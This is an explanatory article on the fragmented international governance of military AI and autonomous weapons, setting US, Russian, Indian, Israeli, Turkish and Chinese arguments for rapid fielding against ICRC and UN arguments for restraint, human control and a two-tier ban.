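# Innovation, restraint and human control in the fragmented governance of military AI

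## Military AI, autonomous weapons and the two disagreements

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any task, from logistics and intelligence to choosing and attacking targets. Its most contested form is the autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional arms. They agree that the existing law of war applies and that people, not machines, are responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about whether new rules are needed.

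Two disputes underlie the fragmented governance of military AI: how far a state should accept limits that its rivals might not, and how much of a decision to use force people may leave to a machine.

### What armed forces use AI for

Some military AI has no direct part in an attack. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), a paper for the UN's disarmament office, includes logistics, training, cyber defence and intelligence analysis among such uses. Software that searches satellite images for the movement of an opponent's forces is a typical example.

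Decision-support systems are more directly involved in attacks. They analyse data and propose targets or actions, and a person formally decides. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described a network of AI agents that informs commanders faster and keeps human judgment at the centre of targeting, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

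An autonomous weapon can attack without a human deciding on the particular target. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters by itself. The Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis from Just Security.

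These uses overlap. The satellite software that warns of an attack can also supply a list of targets. Unal and Richard describe a continuum from "upstream" tasks, such as forecasting weather and estimating collateral damage, to "downstream" tasks, such as selecting and engaging a target. A commander who approves a strike may therefore rely on the output of several programs, none of which is a weapon. Rules that cover only autonomous weapons do not apply to most of that software.

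### Autonomy belongs to functions

AI and autonomy are different, and a weapon can have either without the other. A landmine contains no AI, yet it explodes when a person or vehicle sets it off, without anyone deciding at that moment that it should. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore treats such mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The ICRC, or International Committee of the Red Cross, promotes the law of war and campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The US directive on these weapons leaves mines out, a small sign that the definition remains unsettled.

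It makes more sense to call particular functions of a machine autonomous than the whole machine. A drone takes off, navigates, searches, tracks, selects a target and fires, and engineers can automate some of these functions and leave the rest to a person. For the ICRC, the functions that determine whether a drone is an autonomous weapon are selecting a target and applying force to it, so autonomous navigation does not make it one, and neither does the ability to lock on to a target that someone has already chosen.

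Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, shows the difference. Much of the mission ran without a pilot's control, but people had still chosen what to hit. Operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their own flight paths, even after losing the radio signal, and use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets.

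A fully autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. Its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or radar signals, and the system compares these readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, a type of armoured vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon knows the profile and the area, but not exactly which object it will strike, or when or where. Most of the legal argument starts from this gap in knowledge.

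### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and researchers often describe supervision by the operator's place in a "loop" of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch.
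- With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets itself, while an operator watches and can stop it. Many of the close-in guns that defend ships against incoming missiles work in this way.
- With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks without further intervention. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025, as a weapon of this sort.

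The phrases are less exact than they look, because a weapon's category depends on orders as well as engineering. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can recognise and track targets by themselves. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. A change of policy could move the drone into another category without a change to its hardware.

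A second difficulty is what counts as selecting a target. Directive 3000.09 lets a human choose a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In a Just Security example, a drone swarm is sent against a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before it arrives. If the drones then hunt the tanks one at a time, it is hard to say whether a person or the software selected them, and the directive does not settle the matter.

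### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs every attack, whatever the weapon. Three of its rules come up often in this debate.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and must spare civilians and soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer fight. A weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over might also hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

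Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Striking a radar on an empty hillside may be lawful even if striking the same radar beside a crowded apartment block is not.

Attackers must take precautions, which are feasible steps to check their targets and reduce harm to civilians. This rule may require a commander to choose a weapon that lets an operator call off the strike over one that does not, if both are available.

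All of these judgments depend on circumstances that can change. A soldier who is a lawful target can become a protected person in seconds by raising both hands in surrender. The ICRC therefore holds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must assess in advance every strike it might make, throughout the area and period of its operation. This is manageable for a gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea, but much harder for a drone that searches a city. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law.

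### Binding rules, political commitments and the CCW

A state that breaks the rules of IHL violates international law. A new treaty would also be legally binding, but only on the states that joined it. Non-binding rules, such as declarations, guiding principles and codes of practice, are political commitments. Governments can agree on them faster, and they can shape training and procurement, but a state does not violate international law by ignoring them.

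The main forum for binding rules on autonomous weapons has been the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It consists of a framework agreement with general provisions and five protocols that prohibit or restrict specific weapons, including mines and incendiary weapons. Any party may propose a further protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a case in which states banned a weapon before anyone had used it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would like to follow that precedent.

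A state can join the convention without joining every protocol. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025) lists 128 parties to the convention and 111 to the laser protocol. So even a successfully negotiated protocol might not bind some of the states whose weapons matter most.

The larger obstacle is the consensus rule, which governs decisions in both the CCW and its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body in which states discuss autonomous weapons. In practice, one government can block a text that a hundred others want. The rule keeps the major military powers in the talks, and a treaty without them would do less. But it also encourages wording loose enough for opponents to interpret in their own way. For example, under one of the guiding principles that the parties endorsed in 2019, interaction between humans and machines "may take various forms" at various stages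 of a weapon's life. A government that wants an operator to approve each strike can accept that wording, and so can one that thinks careful testing before deployment is enough.

### Two questions that can come apart

Debates over military AI involve two separate questions, one about limits and one about human control. The first is whether to hold back while a rival presses on, which is a problem with any useful weapon, including one that a person aims and fires by hand. The second is whether a machine may select a human target, and it would remain a problem even for a country with no rivals. Many governments want either fast development with few rules or a treaty with strict human control, which can make the two questions look like one.

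The answers can diverge within one country. The United States wants rapid fielding and has resisted a ban, but it also insists on human judgment. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, the government did not support a ban as of January 2025, and some senior defence leaders have said the country may have to build such weapons if its competitors do. Yet Directive 3000.09 requires every system to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a draft law that would write this standard into statute. That month the president also told the Pentagon in a memorandum to speed up its use of AI and, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes, to update the directive within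 90 days.

It is unclear how much that insistence requires, because "appropriate" is flexible by design. A US government paper of 2018 explained that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The position is still coherent, because a government can believe both that commanders must stay responsible for the use of force and that a treaty would constrain it but not its rival.

The reverse combination is also possible. A government could campaign for a treaty that bans only a very narrow class of weapons, such as those that nobody can switch off once launched. It would then appear to support limits while conceding almost nothing on human control.

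The two questions are separate, but they can affect each other, mainly through speed. An army that expects its opponent to react at machine speed has a reason to remove people from decisions, whatever it thinks about human control in principle. The revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed, makes this link. It envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop, and suggests that the pace of war and adversaries' advances may require fully autonomous systems. Asked about the document, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, NDTV reports. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present, but they also show how fear of a rival can weaken a commitment to human control.

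A common explanation for the long stalemate is that these disagreements are structural, meaning they are rooted in each state's military capabilities, the threats it faces, its arms industry and its existing legal commitments. Governments cannot quickly change any of these, so the same quarrel is likely to recur in every forum, however skilful the chair or the drafting.

That claim needs testing and may be wrong or only partly right. If it holds, states should take much the same positions in the CCW, in the UN General Assembly and at summits outside the UN, and should mostly keep them when a new government takes office. If they accept in one forum what they refuse in another, or reverse their positions after an election, procedure and domestic politics explain more than structure does. The consensus rule is a rival explanation, because a single objection can stall a text that nearly every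 other state would accept, and from the outside this looks like a deep division.

### Chronology, 2014 to 2023

The dates below draw mainly on Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

- 2014–2016: CCW parties hold three informal meetings of experts. In 2016 they set up the GGE.
- 2017: The GGE meets for the first time and affirms that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons.
- 2018: The group adopts ten guiding principles. It also records four options: a treaty, a political declaration, more work on existing law and human-machine interaction, or no new legal measures.
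- 2019: The group adds an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction. In November the parties endorse the full set, which the CCW's *Final report* (2019) reproduces. They cannot agree to start work on a legal instrument, the Arms Control Association reports.
- 2020–2021: The group twice fails to agree on substantive conclusions, and its chairs issue summaries instead.
- 2022: A brief report restates that states bear responsibility for unlawful acts involving these weapons.
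- 2023: The group concludes that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The parties then give the GGE a new mandate for 2024 and 2025: to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept that phrase, because it left open whether the instrument would bind anyone.

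## The case for putting military innovation first

The open wording of the 2023 mandate suited governments that did not want to wait for new rules. These governments hold some version of the innovation-first position, which is that armed forces should develop and field AI quickly and that new international limits can come later, if at all. Supporters argue that speed decides wars, that rivals will not wait, that better sensing and precision can spare civilians, and that early limits would stigmatise or freeze a young technology.

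Governments weigh these arguments differently. The United States relies mostly on arguments about speed and rivalry, Russia on those about precision and the claim that existing law is adequate, and India and Israel on the danger of stigma. China is harder to classify because it builds military AI on a large scale while calling for new rules.

### Speed, rivals and the fear of stigma

In battle, each side repeatedly observes, works out what is happening, decides and acts. A side that completes this cycle faster can strike before its opponent has understood its last move. AI can shorten the cycle by sorting sensor data and proposing actions in seconds. Governments whose views the Secretary-General collected for the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) named speed, both in analysing information and in making decisions, as a chief advantage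 of AI. They also worried about the shrinking time for decisions.

If speed matters this much, a state that falls behind is in danger. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate at the Harvard research centre in which one team defended rapid acceleration. That team called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk and first-mover advantage the best deterrent. It argued that a lead in AI might prove so decisive that the United States could not risk slowing down until legislators had written proper rules. It preferred an imperfect strategy now to waiting for a perfect one. Both teams thought fast development was crucial, but they disagreed about whether rapid acceleration was an effective strategy or would lead to escalation.

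The case for military innovation is also humanitarian. Several governments told the UN that AI could be more accurate than people and make fewer mistakes. AI could give commanders a clearer picture of the civilians around a target, which could help them apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Machines could also take over dangerous work from soldiers, such as disposing of unexploded bombs.

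Opponents of early limits argue that if these technologies might protect civilians, a treaty that brands them as illegitimate could discourage the research that would make them safer. Israel argued in a 2025 submission to the UN that AI "should not be negatively stigmatized" because it may help armies comply with IHL. In a 2024 paper on autonomous weapons, Israel had urged governments to move carefully because their understanding of the technology would change as it developed. A rule written for current sensors might not suit later ones, and treaties are hard to amend.

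### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, made the argument from speed official policy. His strategy orders the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth wants officers and officials to ask how they would have designed each procedure if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it rather than just add AI to it. He writes that "speed wins" because military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future.

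Hegseth wants the department to be able to deploy the latest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of their public release, on the grounds that it cannot work with models that are months or years old. Suppliers' ability to meet this deadline becomes a primary criterion for buying models. The GenAI.mil platform is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models at every level of classification.

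Seven "pace-setting projects" come first. Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Agent Network covers battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). It matches the network of AI agents that the Pentagon's AI chief described in June. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration, and its leaders report to senior officials every month. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

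To meet these deadlines, Hegseth set out to remove approval steps. A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of barriers includes ordinary bureaucracy, such as rules on contracting and hiring, but also certification and test and evaluation, the procedures that show whether a system works. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

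The board's power could extend to autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09, which sets a standard of human judgment for them, is department policy rather than statute. Hegseth's wording does not name the directive but is broad enough to cover it. The draft law that the Senate Armed Services Committee backed in June would put the standard outside the board's power.

Critics have focused on one sentence of the strategy, in which Hegseth asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is how far a system pursues what its designers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the term, estimate either risk or distinguish between uses. The trade is easy to accept for a program that drafts routine paperwork, but for one that ranks targets it means accepting some chance that the software will pursue something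 other than the commander's purpose.

A later presidential memorandum requires more assurance that national-security AI is reliable, robust beyond expected conditions, steerable to the commander's intent and controllable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The government will do the testing itself and write assurance into its contracts. These demands are in tension with the January strategy, because a model that cannot be steered to the commander's intent is imperfectly aligned, and 30 days is a short time to discover that.

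The January strategy also requires contracts to permit "any lawful use" of a model, a demand central to the department's later dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

### How other governments differ

Russia is the most open opponent of new limits. In September 2026 the parties to the CCW met to prepare for their November review conference. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the Russian delegate said there was no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages. The delegate accepted human control over these weapons but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

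Russia's case rests on the performance of autonomous weapons more than on speed. It contends that well-designed ones would be more precise, combine data from more sensors and be immune to fatigue and stress, according to *No New Rules Needed* (2026), a Lieber Institute commentary by the researcher Gerald Mako. It concludes that existing law is enough and that how to apply it is a sovereign matter. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." Russia has voted accordingly, opposing the draft resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee in both 2023 and 2024, as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024)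 confirms.

The United States is more accommodating in Geneva than the January strategy might suggest. In September its delegate welcomed the elements of an instrument that the GGE had just agreed, and asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies. But it did not accept a deadline for binding rules. At the November conference around 100 countries wanted such rules within a relatively short time, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* concludes that the United States and Russia both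 want "a freer hand" to develop these weapons.

India accepts more than either of them. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate calls the agreed elements a strong and balanced foundation and asks the review conference to endorse them. India also wants governments to exchange experience of applying those elements at home. Its reservations concern what comes next. It wants any framework to leave room for legitimate research and peaceful uses, avoid stigmatising the technology, and recognise that states live in "different security realities". India has long had tense borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, so it might lose a good deal from a limit that would not harm a more secure country. It therefore prefers further structured deliberation to an early negotiation.

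Israel wants to remain free to judge each operation on its facts. It told the UN in 2024 that existing law is sufficient for any future use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict. It also objected to judging the legality of these weapons by their capabilities without considering where an army intends to use them and what role people play. A weapon that would be unlawful in a crowded street might be lawful at sea, and a ban on the weapon would rule out both uses. Israel does accept political commitments, and has endorsed a US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI that leaves decisions about particular weapons to governments.

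Turkey also prefers non-binding rules. According to a United Nations transcript of the September expert session, it called the agreed elements a significant achievement and a solid basis for future work. Antena 3 reports that in November Turkey was among the arms-producing countries that opposed a new binding law and argued for a non-binding agreement. Such an agreement would leave the Turkish armed forces and drone industry free to act within existing law. Turkey may be less opposed to a binding law than Russia is, however, since Antena 3 also describes NATO countries in general as supporting a new protocol or being open to one.

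China supports new rules in its official statements. At the September meeting, its delegate favoured new rules for emerging technologies and wanted the CCW to balance security against humanitarian concerns, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session. Antena 3 reported that, in November, China was also among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

China's armed forces have been buying AI for a wide range of tasks. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed thousands of procurement requests that the People's Liberation Army had issued since 2022. Hiebert writes that they found prototypes for piloting uncrewed combat vehicles, tracking ships, and identifying and striking targets on land, at sea and in space. State television has shown armed robot dogs in combat drills.

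Hiebert calls China's position strategically ambiguous. The two halves of that position are compatible if China expects the new rules to cover only weapons it does not plan to build, so its support for a protocol means little until the protocol's scope is known. The procurement requests support the American claim that rivals are not waiting. But the Georgetown researchers suggest that China's leaders also want automation because they distrust their own officers, many of whom they have purged. To the extent that this is true, China would build these systems whatever the United States did.

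### Does faster fielding bring an advantage?

"Speed" can mean how fast a weapon reacts, how fast a headquarters plans or how fast a ministry installs new software. Reaction time can decide an engagement, since a defensive gun must fire before the missile strikes. That doesn't show that an army will fight better if it installs each new model within 30 days rather than in six months.

Hegseth offers no figures for that second claim. The argument rests on an analogy with the commercial AI industry, where small teams compete, release products early and correct them after feedback. The analogy has some force, because armies learn by using equipment, and the strategy calls for constant field experiments to speed up that learning. But a peacetime army rarely meets its enemy, so unlike a software company that hears from its users every day, it can adopt a tool widely without learning how the tool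 performs against an opponent trying to deceive it.

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 is evidence of a faster pace. The Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, Antena 3 reports, and the United States and Israel have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Iran and Gaza. These numbers make it plausible that AI lets a force attack more targets in less time, but they do not show how many of the targets mattered or how many the same force would have struck without the software. They also do not test the 30-day rule, which concerns a model's age, not whether an army uses AI.

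Relying on publicly released models also has a drawback, because other countries can often buy the same model, or a close competitor, soon after its release. Any lasting American advantage would then have to come from better data, training and integration. The strategy partly reflects this by listing two decades of operational data among the country's advantages.

The department may eventually produce better evidence. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also orders measures of "mission impact". But adoption is far easier to count, so managers who must report monthly have a reason to favour it. A useful test would compare units that received a new model early with similar units that received it late, on tasks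 that matter in war.

### Does AI make force more precise?

A precise weapon hits the point at which someone aimed it, but precision does not make that point a lawful target or the attack worth the expected harm to civilians. AI guidance can help with the aim, and image recognition may help to identify the target, but neither prevents a commander from choosing to attack civilians.

In the war in Ukraine, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, and casualties from these drones rose by 120% from 2024, according to the Lieber Institute commentary. Some of the Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that resists jamming, so the operator keeps control until the strike. Mako describes Russian forces using such drones to hunt civilians. To Mako, Ukraine's use of AI appears to have been more restrained and to have brought some gains in precision, though the commentary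 gives no comparable casualty figures.

This is good evidence against the idea that precision alone makes weapons protect civilians. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because people were steering many of these drones. The casualty figures also do not show that the average strike became less accurate, since both sides were using more drones.

That growth is a problem for the humanitarian argument because total civilian harm depends on the number of strikes as well as the harm each one does. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.2 civilians each, or 20 in total. If AI halves the average to 0.1 but allows the army to carry out 300 strikes, the total rises to 30. Supporters of innovation might answer that the additional strikes would end the war sooner, but that claim needs its own evidence.

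The governments that told the United Nations about greater accuracy from AI were mostly describing its potential. Their hope is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as warning an operator that people are near a target. The general claim that military AI spares civilians remains unproven.

### Testing, error and the cost of delay

In *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, Ariga (2026) argues that the American strategy is dangerous because it treats deliberation and review as liabilities. Without firm safeguards, Ariga argues, rapid deployment may multiply errors instead of reducing them. A tired analyst may mistake a bus for a troop carrier once, but software with the same fault can repeat the error in every image it examines until somebody notices. Governments raised several such faults with the UN, including target selection errors, corrupted data and behaviour that designers did not intend. They also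 raised automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine too readily, which makes it less likely that anyone will notice a fault.

Frequent updates add to the difficulty because a new model may behave differently from the one it replaces, so a successful test of the old version is only limited evidence about the new one. An army that changes models every month or two must either test continuously or use models without fully knowing how they behave. Ariga warns that allied countries whose forces connect to American systems could also deploy software that has not passed the safeguards they publicly support.

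Supporters of speed can reply that delay can also lead to deaths. Armies fight with or without AI, and older methods kill soldiers and civilians by mistake too. If a new system would detect buried mines or warn of civilians inside a building, each month it waits for approval leaves people exposed to a danger it could have reduced. A regulator who counts only the accidents that new technology causes will miss these deaths, because nobody can identify the people an earlier decision would have saved.

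This argument works against pointless paperwork but is weak against testing, because it depends on the new system being better than the old one, which an army usually learns by testing it. It therefore supports more test ranges, more evaluators and quicker decisions once the results are in. It would justify skipping a test only if waiting had serious consequences and a failure could do little harm, as might be the case for a machine that searches for mines under supervision.

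Target selection is the hardest case, partly because the risks of delay and of error fall on different people. Waiting too long for a useful system endangers an army's own soldiers, while fielding a faulty one also endangers civilians who live near the targets and have no say in how the army weighs the two risks.

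## The case for restraint and binding rules

International law can limit the risks that armies impose on civilians. Supporters of restraint want states to agree on limits, preferably binding, for autonomous weapons before armies come to depend on these weapons. Supporters include the ICRC, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the governments of Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan, and campaign groups led by the Stop Killer Robots coalition.

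In October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on governments to negotiate a binding instrument by 2026 and argued that clear red lines "will benefit all States", according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. The CCW parties soon agreed on a mandate that did not include negotiations. Stop Killer Robots suggested in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the mandate's supporters wanted a long one to keep the work out of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

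By March 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026), the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, was saying that governments would realistically miss the deadline. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August, warning that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously. The November conference gave governments two more years. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. This wording leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

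### Legal judgment and responsibility

The legal argument for restraint is that applying IHL takes judgment, and the law assigns that judgment to people. Some duties of precaution fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that software can carry out technical tasks but cannot determine whether an attack is lawful. One of its examples is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them remains protected from attack. But one who is helping the enemy is taking part in the fighting and can be a lawful target, even though a camera might record the same images in both cases.

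Even deliberate signals can be ambiguous. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to raise it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

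Soldiers misread such scenes too, and engineers could program a weapon to hold its fire in doubtful cases. But a soldier on the spot can wait or call out a warning, whereas a commander who activated a weapon an hour earlier had to judge the scene before it happened. This is a strong argument for short missions against targets whose status rarely changes, but it is not an argument against every autonomous weapon, and the ICRC does not present it as one.

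Supporters of a treaty also fear that nobody will answer for unlawful deaths. Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a bus full of civilians. The commander might say that the drone had passed its tests, the programmer that the army used it in untested conditions, and the operator that they followed procedures. Criminal law usually punishes people for what they intended or knew, so all three might escape conviction. In their August appeal, published by the ICRC, Guterres and Spoljaric warned that responsibility for errors and breaches would become harder to establish.

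Governments in the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems have accepted part of this argument. Their December draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), includes the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and requires states to investigate incidents that may involve violations. The Stop Killer Robots coalition welcomed the principle in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) but argued that responsibility also requires meaningful human control, which means that people must understand, limit and answer for each use of force. Without such control, an army might punish an officer who could not have foreseen or stopped the strike.

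The gap in responsibility is real but narrower than it may seem. A state is responsible for the unlawful acts of its armed forces, whichever component failed. The ICRC also argues that a commander who uses a weapon without sufficiently understanding its effects violates the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone acted reasonably and the weapon still selected the wrong target. A faulty shell can also hit the wrong place, but a faulty autonomous weapon can search for and attack the wrong people.

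### Killing by sensor profile

Better sensors and fuller records might one day meet many of these concerns, but the argument from dignity would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. An autonomous weapon used against people attacks anyone who matches its target profile, although nobody has considered whether that particular person should die. Guterres has called machines that can kill without human intervention "morally repugnant", according to CUAS Hub's *UN leader calls for ban on lethal autonomous weapons*.

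In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned of the related danger of algorithmic bias. If engineers developed a profile with data mostly about one population, the weapon might misidentify members of another more often. Better data could reduce that error but would not answer the objection to killing by profile.

A critic can reply that artillery crews also kill people they never see. Supporters of a ban might answer that the crew at least chose to fire at a particular place and time. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a commander who sends an autonomous drone over a trench also chooses a place and has a reason. People who think death by algorithm is worse than death by shellfire would object however low the error rate, so they want a ban on such weapons rather than limits on their use.

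### Spread, escalation and the advantage of acting early

Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that unless states prohibited autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could gain easier access to them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also raises concerns about police use. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, a standard the ICRC thinks anti-personnel autonomous weapons would probably fail.

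A treaty could make autonomous weapons harder for criminals to get, even though criminals would ignore it. Under the rolling text, states would refrain from manufacturing or transferring those that cannot comply with IHL. That would do less to stop someone from combining a commercial drone with image-recognition software, so a ban would probably slow their spread without ending it.

Autonomous weapons on opposing sides might escalate a conflict by interacting in ways that neither side intended, before commanders could intervene. Governments might also be readier to attack if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Both dangers are plausible, but they are predictions, and some autonomous weapons could have the opposite effect. A reliable missile defence, for example, might give a government time to find out what was happening before it retaliated.

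Acting early matters because armies find it easier to give up weapons they do not yet rely on, as the ban on blinding lasers showed. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under human supervision. A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would therefore disrupt most armies less today than after they had trained units and planned campaigns around them.

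Supporters sometimes weaken the case for acting early by insisting that autonomous weapons have already arrived. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as a reality that is spreading fast, yet PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed their use in battle. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless PBS meant newer weapons that hunt people, because defensive guns that attack missiles by themselves have been in service for years. The case for acting early is strongest for these newer weapons, though drones such as Russia's V2U suggest that little time may be left.

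The ICRC also addresses the Israeli and Indian worry about stigma. It notes that bans on weapons aimed at people have not stopped armies from developing similar technology, such as lasers and anti-vehicle mines, for use against objects.

### The two-tier approach

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC explained its version in its August 2026 working paper for the GGE's final session. It accepted the group's draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a tighter limit on the objects that other autonomous weapons may attack.

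The ICRC would prohibit two kinds of weapon. The first is weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, which could include weapons that keep learning after activation and swarms whose behaviour nobody can predict with enough confidence. The GGE's draft report of July 2026 contained this ban, but negotiators dropped it in September. The second is weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people.

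All remaining autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These objects are military no matter who uses them, so their status is unlikely to change between activation and strike. By contrast, a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry commuters in the afternoon, so a commander who activated a weapon at noon could not be sure whether it would hit soldiers or commuters.

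The ICRC's position paper of December 2025 lists all the limits on permitted weapons, including some that the working paper omits. The ICRC calls for limits on how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many times it may strike. The ICRC would allow these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. As far as feasible, an operator must also be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. If that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

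The limits on time, area and scale are all meant to reduce the number of situations that the commander must foresee when activating the weapon, since each additional hour, square kilometre or strike adds more. The ICRC gives no figures, which is sensible because an hour of operation that is safe at sea may be reckless in a town. But without figures, governments that accept the same rule could apply it very differently.

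Some of these limits are stricter than IHL, which allows an army to attack a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross, or a target near civilians if the expected harm is not excessive. The ICRC says it wants to go beyond existing law where necessary. Governments that consider current law sufficient are therefore right that the proposal would do more than clarify it.

### How the rules would apply to three weapons

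A ship's missile-defence gun would remain legal. Incoming missiles are military objectives by nature, the gun covers a small area around the ship, and the crew can supervise it and cancel an attack. On the open sea it meets the ICRC's conditions easily. In a crowded harbour, a strict reading of the rule on civilians would forbid the crew to use the automatic mode even as a missile approached. Negotiators would probably need to make an exception for such emergencies or define the area that must be free of civilians.

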